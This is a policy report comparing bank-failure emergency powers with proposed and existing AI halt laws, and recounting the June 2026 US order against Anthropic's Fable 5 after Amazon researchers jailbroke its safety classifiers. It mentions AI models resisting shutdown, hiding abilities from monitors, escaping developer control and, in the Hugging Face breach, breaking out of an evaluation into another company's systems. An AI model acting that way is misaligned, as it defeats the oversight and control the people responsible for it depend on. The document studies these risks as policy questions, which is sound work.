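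Martin Gruenberg, the FDIC's chairman in 2024, acknowledged that until the agency successfully closes one of the largest American banking groups, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). The votes may not be hard to get, since the same bodies approved a similar decision very quickly in March 2023. Keeping a global bank's subsidiaries open while its parent fails is harder, because it depends on foreign regulators and trading partners who could seize assets or cancel contracts to protect themselves. Title II therefore shows how Congress wrote a single-firm power, but not how well such a power works.

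Even the large bank failures of 2023 did not require it, because regional banking groups keep almost all their business inside an insured bank, which the FDIC can close under the older law.

### The same split in FDIC guarantees

When an insured bank fails, the FDIC covers each depositor up to $250,000. Since 1991 it has had to close failed banks by the method that costs its insurance fund least, which usually leaves larger depositors exposed to losses. Congress adopted this requirement after the banking crisis of the 1980s, when officials often kept troubled banks open, which increased the eventual losses. Congress also allowed a "systemic risk exception" for cases where the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability.

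Officials used the exception five times in 2008 and 2009, never for a bank in receivership, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). Three of the uses concerned named banks that were still open. The FDIC agreed to guarantee part of $312 billion in assets so that Citigroup could buy Wachovia, but another buyer made an offer that needed no guarantee. The FDIC also helped guarantee $306 billion of Citigroup's assets and offered similar support for $118 billion at Bank of America, which later paid a fee to cancel the arrangement. The other two uses were general programs. One guaranteed new bank debt and certain business deposits across the industry, and it included healthy banks unless they opted out. The other, for old loans that banks wanted to sell, never got beyond a pilot.

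One clause had thus supported both rescues of individual banks and help for the whole industry. The Dodd-Frank Act separated these uses by confining the exception to banks in receivership and creating, in sections 1104 to 1106, a new procedure for general guarantees. The table compares both with the Orderly Liquidation Authority.

| | Orderly Liquidation Authority | Systemic risk exception since 2010 | General FDIC guarantees since 2010 |
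|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | One failing financial company that is not an insured bank | An insured bank in FDIC receivership | Solvent banks and their holding companies |
| Trigger | The company's default, or danger of it, with serious effects on financial stability | A finding that the cheapest closure would cause serious harm | A "liquidity event" across the market |
| Approval | Usually two-thirds of the Fed and FDIC boards, then the Treasury Secretary | Two-thirds of both boards, then the Treasury Secretary | Two-thirds of both boards, the Treasury Secretary and Congress |
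| Effect on the firm | It closes | It closes, but the FDIC can protect its depositors | It stays open and pays a fee |
| Who pays for a shortfall | Overpaid creditors, then large financial companies | Banks, through a special charge | Firms in the program |

The U.S. Code's *Liquidity event determination* defines a liquidity event as a broad and exceptional fall in market participants' ability to sell assets or borrow against them on normal terms, or an unusual and significant fall in their ability to borrow without security. Trouble at a single bank does not qualify. Any debt guarantee program set up in response must be "widely available" but limited to solvent firms, and it may not provide equity. The law also bars the FDIC from using the systemic risk exception to set up such a program.

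If a bank in the program defaults on guaranteed debt, the FDIC must appoint itself the bank's receiver. If a holding company defaults, regulators must consider seizing it under Title II, and if they don't seize it, it goes into bankruptcy. A firm that can no longer meet the terms of general help is therefore closed individually.

Congress must approve general guarantees by the FDIC, but it does not have to approve Fed lending. The president must ask Congress to approve a maximum amount, and the FDIC cannot issue any guarantees without a joint resolution. A fast-track procedure allows the Senate to take up the request from the fourth day after it arrives and limits debate to ten hours. In March 2020, Congress gave its approval in advance for a program that had to end by December 31 of that year. It also allowed the FDIC to treat a guarantee of non-interest-bearing accounts, which businesses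 often use for payroll, as a debt guarantee.

### March 2023: two named banks and a general program

The government used both kinds of power in a single weekend when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. The FDIC took over the two banks, and the Treasury Secretary, on the recommendation of the FDIC and Fed boards, invoked the systemic risk exception for them, which protected all their depositors, including those above the insurance limit. A company with $10 million at Silicon Valley Bank, for example, had insurance for $250,000 and would otherwise have had to wait to see how much of the remaining $9.75 million the bank's assets could cover. At the same time, the Fed opened its Bank Term Funding Program to banks in general.

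On paper, this followed the rule closely. The two failed banks closed, their shareholders and bondholders got no protection, and the Fed lent only to banks that were still open.

The separation was weaker in its effects, because the decision about two closed banks could also affect banks that stayed open. Officials protected depositors at the two banks mainly to prevent runs elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service argues that this gave banks and large depositors generally reason to worry less about risk. Few people had thought either bank too big to fail. If depositors now expect the same protection at any sizable bank, but not at a small one, small banks may lose business to larger competitors, which would distort competition.

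Some of the help was specific to two named banks. The guarantee benefited their depositors, who had held an estimated $231.1 billion in uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, and the FDIC expects it to cost $16.7 billion. To recover the money, the FDIC charged 110 banks that each had more than $5 billion in uninsured deposits. The law lets the FDIC consider who benefited when it sets such a charge. Charging the banks with the most to fear from a run makes sense only if protecting the two banks' depositors also helped the banks that were charged.

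This overlap may exist partly because the procedures differ in speed. A general FDIC guarantee would have needed a vote in Congress, which the fast-track timetable could not produce over a weekend, while the exception needed no vote. Officials who want to calm a whole market quickly therefore have some incentive to use a power over particular firms and rely on everyone else to infer that other firms would be treated the same way.

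It is hard to say whether the guarantee was necessary. The Congressional Research Service observes that the failure of two mid-sized banks posed little risk in isolation, and that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals on their own. But a wider run could have cost far more than $16.7 billion. Because the guarantee and the Fed's general program were introduced together, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the later calm, or whether the Fed's program would have been enough by itself.

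The episode suggests that a statute can determine which owners lose their company and who may borrow, but has much less control over what other firms and their customers infer when the government acts against one firm. An order halting a single AI developer would have the same limit, because rivals and investors would use it to predict the next order.

Congress left officials more discretion under the exception than under Section 13(3). Yet the Fed's tighter conditions did not stop it from acting in 2020 or 2023, according to a July 2026 Congressional Research Service report. This weakens the argument that emergency powers need loose conditions to be useful. Congress has since added scrutiny without narrowing the power. A law described in the same report requires a failed bank's regulator to account to Congress for its supervision and widens the Government Accountability Office's review whenever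 officials use the exception.

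## Which AI laws and proposals would stop one developer, and which would stop all?

Most AI laws and bills that let an official order a halt target one company at a time. Two such bills were before the U.S. House of Representatives in late 2026, and the European Union already had a similar power. Most proposals for stopping or slowing every developer at once are still outlines by research groups and campaigners. The halt powers resemble the Orderly Liquidation Authority more than Section 13(3), because an official makes a finding about one company and then acts against it.

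### Orders after an incident

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It would put a duty on every large company that sells access to a frontier model and let the government issue emergency orders to any one of them.

Each company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop its system from running, cut off particular accounts or all users, and shut the system down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or going back to an earlier version, for use when there is a credible risk of an incident.

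An emergency order requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to determine, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident "has occurred"; a credible risk is not enough. The bill counts four kinds of incident: resistance to a shutdown; serious unintended harm; a model's concealment of an ability, intention or action from the systems that monitor it; and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Only the second requires any harm, so the Secretary could act if a model disabled its own monitoring software and did nothing else.

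A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable, warn its users where it can, and preserve its records and the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves). It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

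The fine for defying an order is up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's other rules. At the maximum fine, a company that just met the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million a year would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. The largest developers could afford to defy an order for longer.

An order applies only to the company whose model caused the incident, so the Secretary could do nothing about a rival's equally capable model with the same faults until that model also caused an incident.

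### What the Kill Switch Act leaves out

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach and to the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic's models in June. The bill probably would not have covered either event.

The breach began in an evaluation, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Roll Call also reported that one of the models involved was unreleased. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists whether the bill covers such a case as an open question. The government could reasonably argue that the exclusion no longer applied, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a model that has broken into another company's computers has left that environment.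 But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that its model was still trying to complete the test.

The bill is even less suited to the Anthropic case. The Commerce Department acted after researchers found a way around one model's safeguards that would let users exploit its hacking skills. A model that does what a malicious user asks has not necessarily concealed anything, resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own. Even if everyone agreed that the model was dangerous, the Secretary might have to wait for $100 million in damage. The bill's text requires an incident first, although Lieu's office describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

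The bill also covers only companies that offer their systems to others. A developer with investors but no customers could train the world's most capable model and use it to build a better one, and the Secretary would have no power over that developer. An established company might also be exempt for a while, because the bill covers only companies that earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means a particular model, one released in March 2027 would have no earnings from 2026. Its developer would not be covered for that model until January 2028, and by then a newer one would probably have replaced it. If the phrase means all of a company's large systems, there would be no such delay for a company that had already earned enough from its older ones.

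The Department could settle this by rule, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. Those updates would also let officials widen or narrow the group of companies that could receive orders.

The bill's text gives only weak support for an order to stop training. The milder measures that the rules might require include changing how much computing power a system gets, and the Secretary could argue that this covers training. Lieu described the bill more narrowly at an event in October 2026, as a safety measure that would not prevent the development of AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

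### Orders before an incident

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced on the same day, would fill most of these gaps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act before any incident occurs, even if the company has no customers. The power would cover any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

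A catastrophic risk, as the bill defines it, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
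- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" is a weaker requirement than it seems, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The catastrophe itself does not have to be close. A Secretary could argue that any model able to help a terrorist build a biological weapon presents such a risk from the day it is finished. A developer would answer that Congress must have meant "imminent" to limit the power to real emergencies.

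The Secretary can issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary view of the evidence. Unless there is no time, the Secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The company can apply for a hearing within the first ten days of the order. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, and the decision is due within 30 days of the application. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. If the final order came on day 45, the halt could run for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify it again.

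Every FRONTIER Act order must also state what would end it and, if the company could remove the danger, how it could do so. The Kill Switch Act has no end date and no such requirement. A company that violates a FRONTIER Act order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violates one faces up to ten years in prison.

An order also covers modified versions of the named model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company can't evade it by renaming the model. But it binds only the company, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly works with them on the halted activity. A rival that has independently built an equally dangerous model can continue until it receives its own order.

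To stop three leading developers, the Secretary would need three orders, each with its own finding and right to a hearing. If all three had reached the same dangerous capability, issuing the orders on the same day would work much like an industry-wide pause. Neither House bill comes closer to such a pause than this. But the Secretary could not order a fourth developer to stop while its models were still harmless, even if it was likely to overtake the other three during the halt.

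The bill would also make it harder for a president to improvise a wider pause. Federal officials, including the president, could limit a developer's work because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's orders. They could not use another statute for that purpose unless it expressly referred to this part of the Act. The restriction might not cover a pause ordered for a different reason, such as a danger still years away.

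The largest developers would need an outside assessor who could start the process. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The assessor would have continuous access to the company's records and would have to refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours of deciding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could also act without a referral.

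Some commentators think the power would still come too late. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that developers would have to report even a harmless loss of control over a model, while the government could act only on very large dangers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent assessment of AI, supports the bill but wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the bill, wanted to respond to the Hugging Face breach by adding rules on containing models.

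These criticisms matter for the choice of target. An early, limited order, such as one requiring a single company to repair its test environment, would burden the company little and give its rivals little advantage. If officials can act only when a catastrophe is close, their remaining option is usually to stop the model altogether, which affects competition the most.

### Withdrawing a model from the European market

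Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act is the only one of these powers already in force. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

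The Commission needs less evidence of danger than an American official would under either House bill. It may demand measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about harm across the EU. For a withdrawal, the Act requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also talk to the provider first and make any promises the provider makes legally binding.

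The power covers only the supply of a model in Europe, so an American developer that withdrew a model there could keep selling it elsewhere and using it to build the next one. The developer would lose European customers to its rivals but might not slow down.

### Rules that would slow every developer

The AI Futures Project proposes four rules for American frontier companies in general. It would start with the simplest, a pause during which companies could use their computing power only to serve customers, and move to more precise rules as the government learned to enforce them.

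One of these rules would require each company to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, so that a developer couldn't have a friendly customer generate training material and send it back.

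Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, since many projects do both. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay the full cost of work that its competitors could also use. The group would begin with a safety share of about 5 percent, in case companies wasted it, and raise it once the system worked. The government would also measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the shares.

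Another rule would let companies use a model for their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, much longer than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests. A company could still sell its newest model immediately. The rule would have little effect if models improved slowly and a large effect if they improved very fast, so people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to oppose it. Auditors would still have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

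Once the government is ready, the group would prefer a limit on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company's work over a coming period would lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A company above the limit would have to slow down or make its work safer. The group's example is a limit of about 1 percent a month for each of three companies, which would bring the combined risk to roughly 40 percent in 17 months. The group calls this enormously high and offers this limit only because it thinks unrestricted development would be worse.

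A risk limit would apply to every company but stop each one individually. A careless developer might have to halt while a careful one continued, much as bank regulators close an insolvent bank and leave solvent ones open. This makes it fairer to cautious companies than capping everyone at the same fixed share of computing power. It is also the easiest of the four rules to abuse, because nobody can prove that an assessor who put one company's risk at 1.2 percent and another's at 0.9 percent was biased, whereas an auditor can check computing power by counting chips. The AI Futures Project admits this and also expects companies to put pressure on the assessors. A legislature choosing among these rules has to decide whether it is more worried about stopping harmless work or about letting officials pick their targets.

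None of the four rules depends on an incident. The group is confident that strong limits should begin around when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strong limits would be useful now, though all support trials. They believe the government could order a pause with little preparation, but concede that some of their proposals may need approval from Congress.

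### Thresholds and bans

IFP prefers to prepare for a slowdown without starting one. None of its 23 recommendations would create a power to halt AI development. They cover preparation, such as a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal center that tests AI models. Under IFP's "if-then" version of pacing, the government would encourage companies that crossed a risk threshold to move staff and computing power to safety work or to wider use of existing models. IFP has not set the thresholds, and "encourage" could mean anything from a subsidy to a heavy fine.

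IFP also gives five criteria for such policies: they should (1) cover only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, (2) avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, (3) be worth having even if the risks turn out to be small, (4) not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries, and (5) not create a regulator that is likely to be misused. A full pause does badly on the first and fourth criteria because it stops safe and unsafe work alike. The Kill Switch Act does better on the first, but its wide discretion could count against it on the fifth.

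On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying "superintelligence", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that is capable enough to dominate humans. The bill would bind every company equally, although a permanent ban is not a halt in the usual sense. It would be hard to enforce during training, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. Officials would need a rule of thumb, such as a limit on computing power, to decide which training runs to stop.

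A ban on new data centers would affect all developers indirectly, by limiting the supply of computing power. It would not require a finding about any model, and companies could still train with the chips they already have. A developer with plenty of computing power might be barely affected for a year or two, while a smaller rival that was about to expand would have to stop growing. IFP calls a recently proposed ban potentially "draconian" because it would also block uses of AI unrelated to frontier research. Voters are more sympathetic to restrictions. In the November 2026 elections they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These measures apply to places rather than companies, so a developer can often build somewhere else.

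### Progress in Congress by December 2026

Neither House bill had become law by the start of December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ended on January 3. His influence was growing, since House Democrats had elected him to their fourth-highest post on November 18.

The FRONTIER Act was in the Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that his co-author Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would keep state AI laws that are stricter than the federal one, require more incident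 reports, and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. None of these reported changes concerns whom an emergency order can target.

Any bill that does not pass by January 3 has to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. President Trump dismissed calls for strong AI regulation in September, so a veto is possible. Powers to stop a single developer have better prospects than a general pause because they have support in both parties. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, said at the October event that he opposed a moratorium because China would not stop, but he backed a kill switch for dangerous systems. Lieu also rejected slowing AI development in general.

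The table sets out the instruments by target, effect and trigger, with their status at the start of December 2026.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it stops or limits | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | One company that sells access to a large model | Running the model and user access; power over training is doubtful | An incident outside structured testing | In House committee |
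| FRONTIER Act | One frontier developer per order | Development, deployment or internal use | Imminent catastrophic risk | In House committee; Trahan is revising it |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | One model provider | Supply of the model in the EU | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | In force since August 2026 |
| Full pause (AI Futures Project) | All US frontier companies | All improvement of frontier models | A government decision; no incident needed | Proposal |
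| Shares of computing power (AI Futures Project) | All US frontier companies | Most computing power for improving models | The same | Proposal |
| Older models only (AI Futures Project) | All US frontier companies | Use of recent models in AI research | The same | Proposal |
| Risk limit (AI Futures Project) | All US frontier companies, assessed separately | Whatever puts a company above the limit | An assessors' estimate | Proposal |
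| "If-then" plan (IFP) | Companies that do the listed kinds of research | Nothing directly; it moves resources to other work | A threshold not yet set | Proposal |
| Superintelligence ban (Sanders and Casar) | All companies | Development and deployment, permanently | AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | Announced in September 2026 |
| Data center restrictions | Anyone who builds in the area covered | New computing capacity | None | More than 40 ballot measures passed in November 2026 |

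## What happened when the US government halted one developer's models in June 2026?

In June 2026, without waiting for any of these bills, the US Commerce Department restricted two new Anthropic models under export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. The order only barred foreigners from using the models, but Anthropic shut both down for every customer within hours, and the public version stayed offline for 18 days.

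### The release on June 9

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which the company describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations that would use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

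A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behavior, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic says it warned at the launch that no developer could prevent every jailbreak.

Sources close to Anthropic say the government knew about the release in advance. The company had told officials the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, went further and claimed that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it.

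Relations between the government and Anthropic were already poor. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, and officials were unhappy about who was getting access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government approved a list of 111 organizations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have triggered the order without being its only cause.

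### Amazon's warning

Amazon, which sells cloud computing and AI services, has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of the release, and the company told Anthropic. On June 11 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, according to two sources familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers, but the government responded with an order against only Anthropic.

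There is good evidence that Amazon alerted the government. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter separately told Reuters about Jassy's role. Amazon would not confirm it, but Anthropic later wrote that the directive came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials, but did not name them.

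The warning's influence on the decision is less certain. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had called. The warning could have prompted the evaluation, but the evaluators would then have had only about a day to complete it.

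Amazon had reasons not to want a shutdown, since it owned part of Anthropic and sold access to Fable 5 through its cloud service. The case is therefore weak evidence that companies will use emergency powers to hurt rivals. But it shows that a competitor's report can reach a cabinet member within hours, and that the government needs its own way to check such reports.

### The order of June 12

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote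 that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5. In both accounts, officials asked the company to act before ordering it to.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic "until further notice" to get a license before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. American export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

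Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a Commerce regulation, lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter mentioned that general risk but did not explain what was wrong with Fable 5.

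The department can impose such a requirement through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company. It had often sent these letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but using one against an AI model was new. Lawyers question whether a company exports anything when it answers a prompt from abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user never sees the model's weights or source code. It also notes that the order covered every foreigner, although the military-intelligence rule covers a defined set of countries.

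An is-informed letter requires few approvals. Kessler said that no other department had reviewed this one and that the law did not require such a review. The department needed nothing like the "three keys" for seizing a financial company. This helps explain why it could act a day after Jassy's call, though it took much longer to lift the order.

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI on June 2, but it did not provide the authority for the halt. The order told agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Officials had until August to design the tests for determining which models the system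 covered. In July Kessler linked the order to the power used for the halt, saying companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's first public response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), called the finding narrow. It said someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model had identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

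In its June 30 account, Anthropic conceded that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But it said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that is right, keeping this ability from foreigners achieved little, because a Chinese company was already supplying it.

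Officials were concerned about what the model could do without its safeguards. One told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Anthropic compared what this jailbreak had produced with what other models could produce, whereas the official compared what the models could do if their safeguards failed completely. Both comparisons could be correct. A narrow jailbreak is a reason for some concern about a very capable model because it shows that people are finding weaknesses, and Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic had said so at the launch, so the narrow jailbreak added little to what officials could already have known.

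The best outside judgment comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, since the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system would normally ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she is not fully independent. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

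The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of what the jailbreak produced, but most of it comes from the company or from people it briefed. Nolan recounts that Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. This claim is unconfirmed but would change the assessment if true. The basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

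Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases. That depends on the standard. If any successful jailbreak justifies a shutdown, Anthropic is probably right, because security experts think every current model is vulnerable to some jailbreak. If the standard was a jailbreak of a model at Mythos's level, then in the government's view it applied only to Anthropic in June, and it would apply to other developers once their models reached that level. Lutnick's letter stated neither standard, so rivals had to guess what it was.

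### The return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend and met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick let the company give Mythos 5 to approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The approved list contained more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, which remained under the order. This makes sense if the main concern was who would use a model, because the government could check a list of 100 organizations but not the general public.

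Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. However, the classifier also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

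Anthropic itself announced further commitments to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane observes that Lutnick's letter did not define what would justify reimposing the requirement, provide for notice or a hearing, or set a standard for other developers.

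Anthropic began to draft a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A government could use a minimum score as a trigger that applied to any company, though companies that might themselves meet the trigger would write the first draft of the standard.

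In a June 18 letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), House members asked the department whether it had sent or planned to send equivalent letters to other frontier developers. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to all.

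### The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave the model to about 20 companies, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. The company said this was not its preferred way to release models, and it connected the arrangement to the June 2 executive order, whose testing system did not yet exist.

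The administration lifted the limits after CAISI had tested the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released it broadly on July 9.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | A binding order with criminal and civil penalties | A request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who lost access | Foreigners under the order; all customers in practice | Everyone except about 20 approved companies at first |
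| Duration | 18 days for Fable 5; 14 for the first Mythos 5 users | 13 days |
| How it ended | New safeguards and promises to the government | Government testing |

Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using, while OpenAI only had to delay selling a new one. GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done, stayed on sale throughout. But the two restrictions lasted a similar time, which suggests that officials were starting to apply a rough general policy to the most capable models. They dealt with each company separately, and OpenAI's agreement was voluntary only in a limited sense, since it had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused.

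### Customers and rivals during the 18 days

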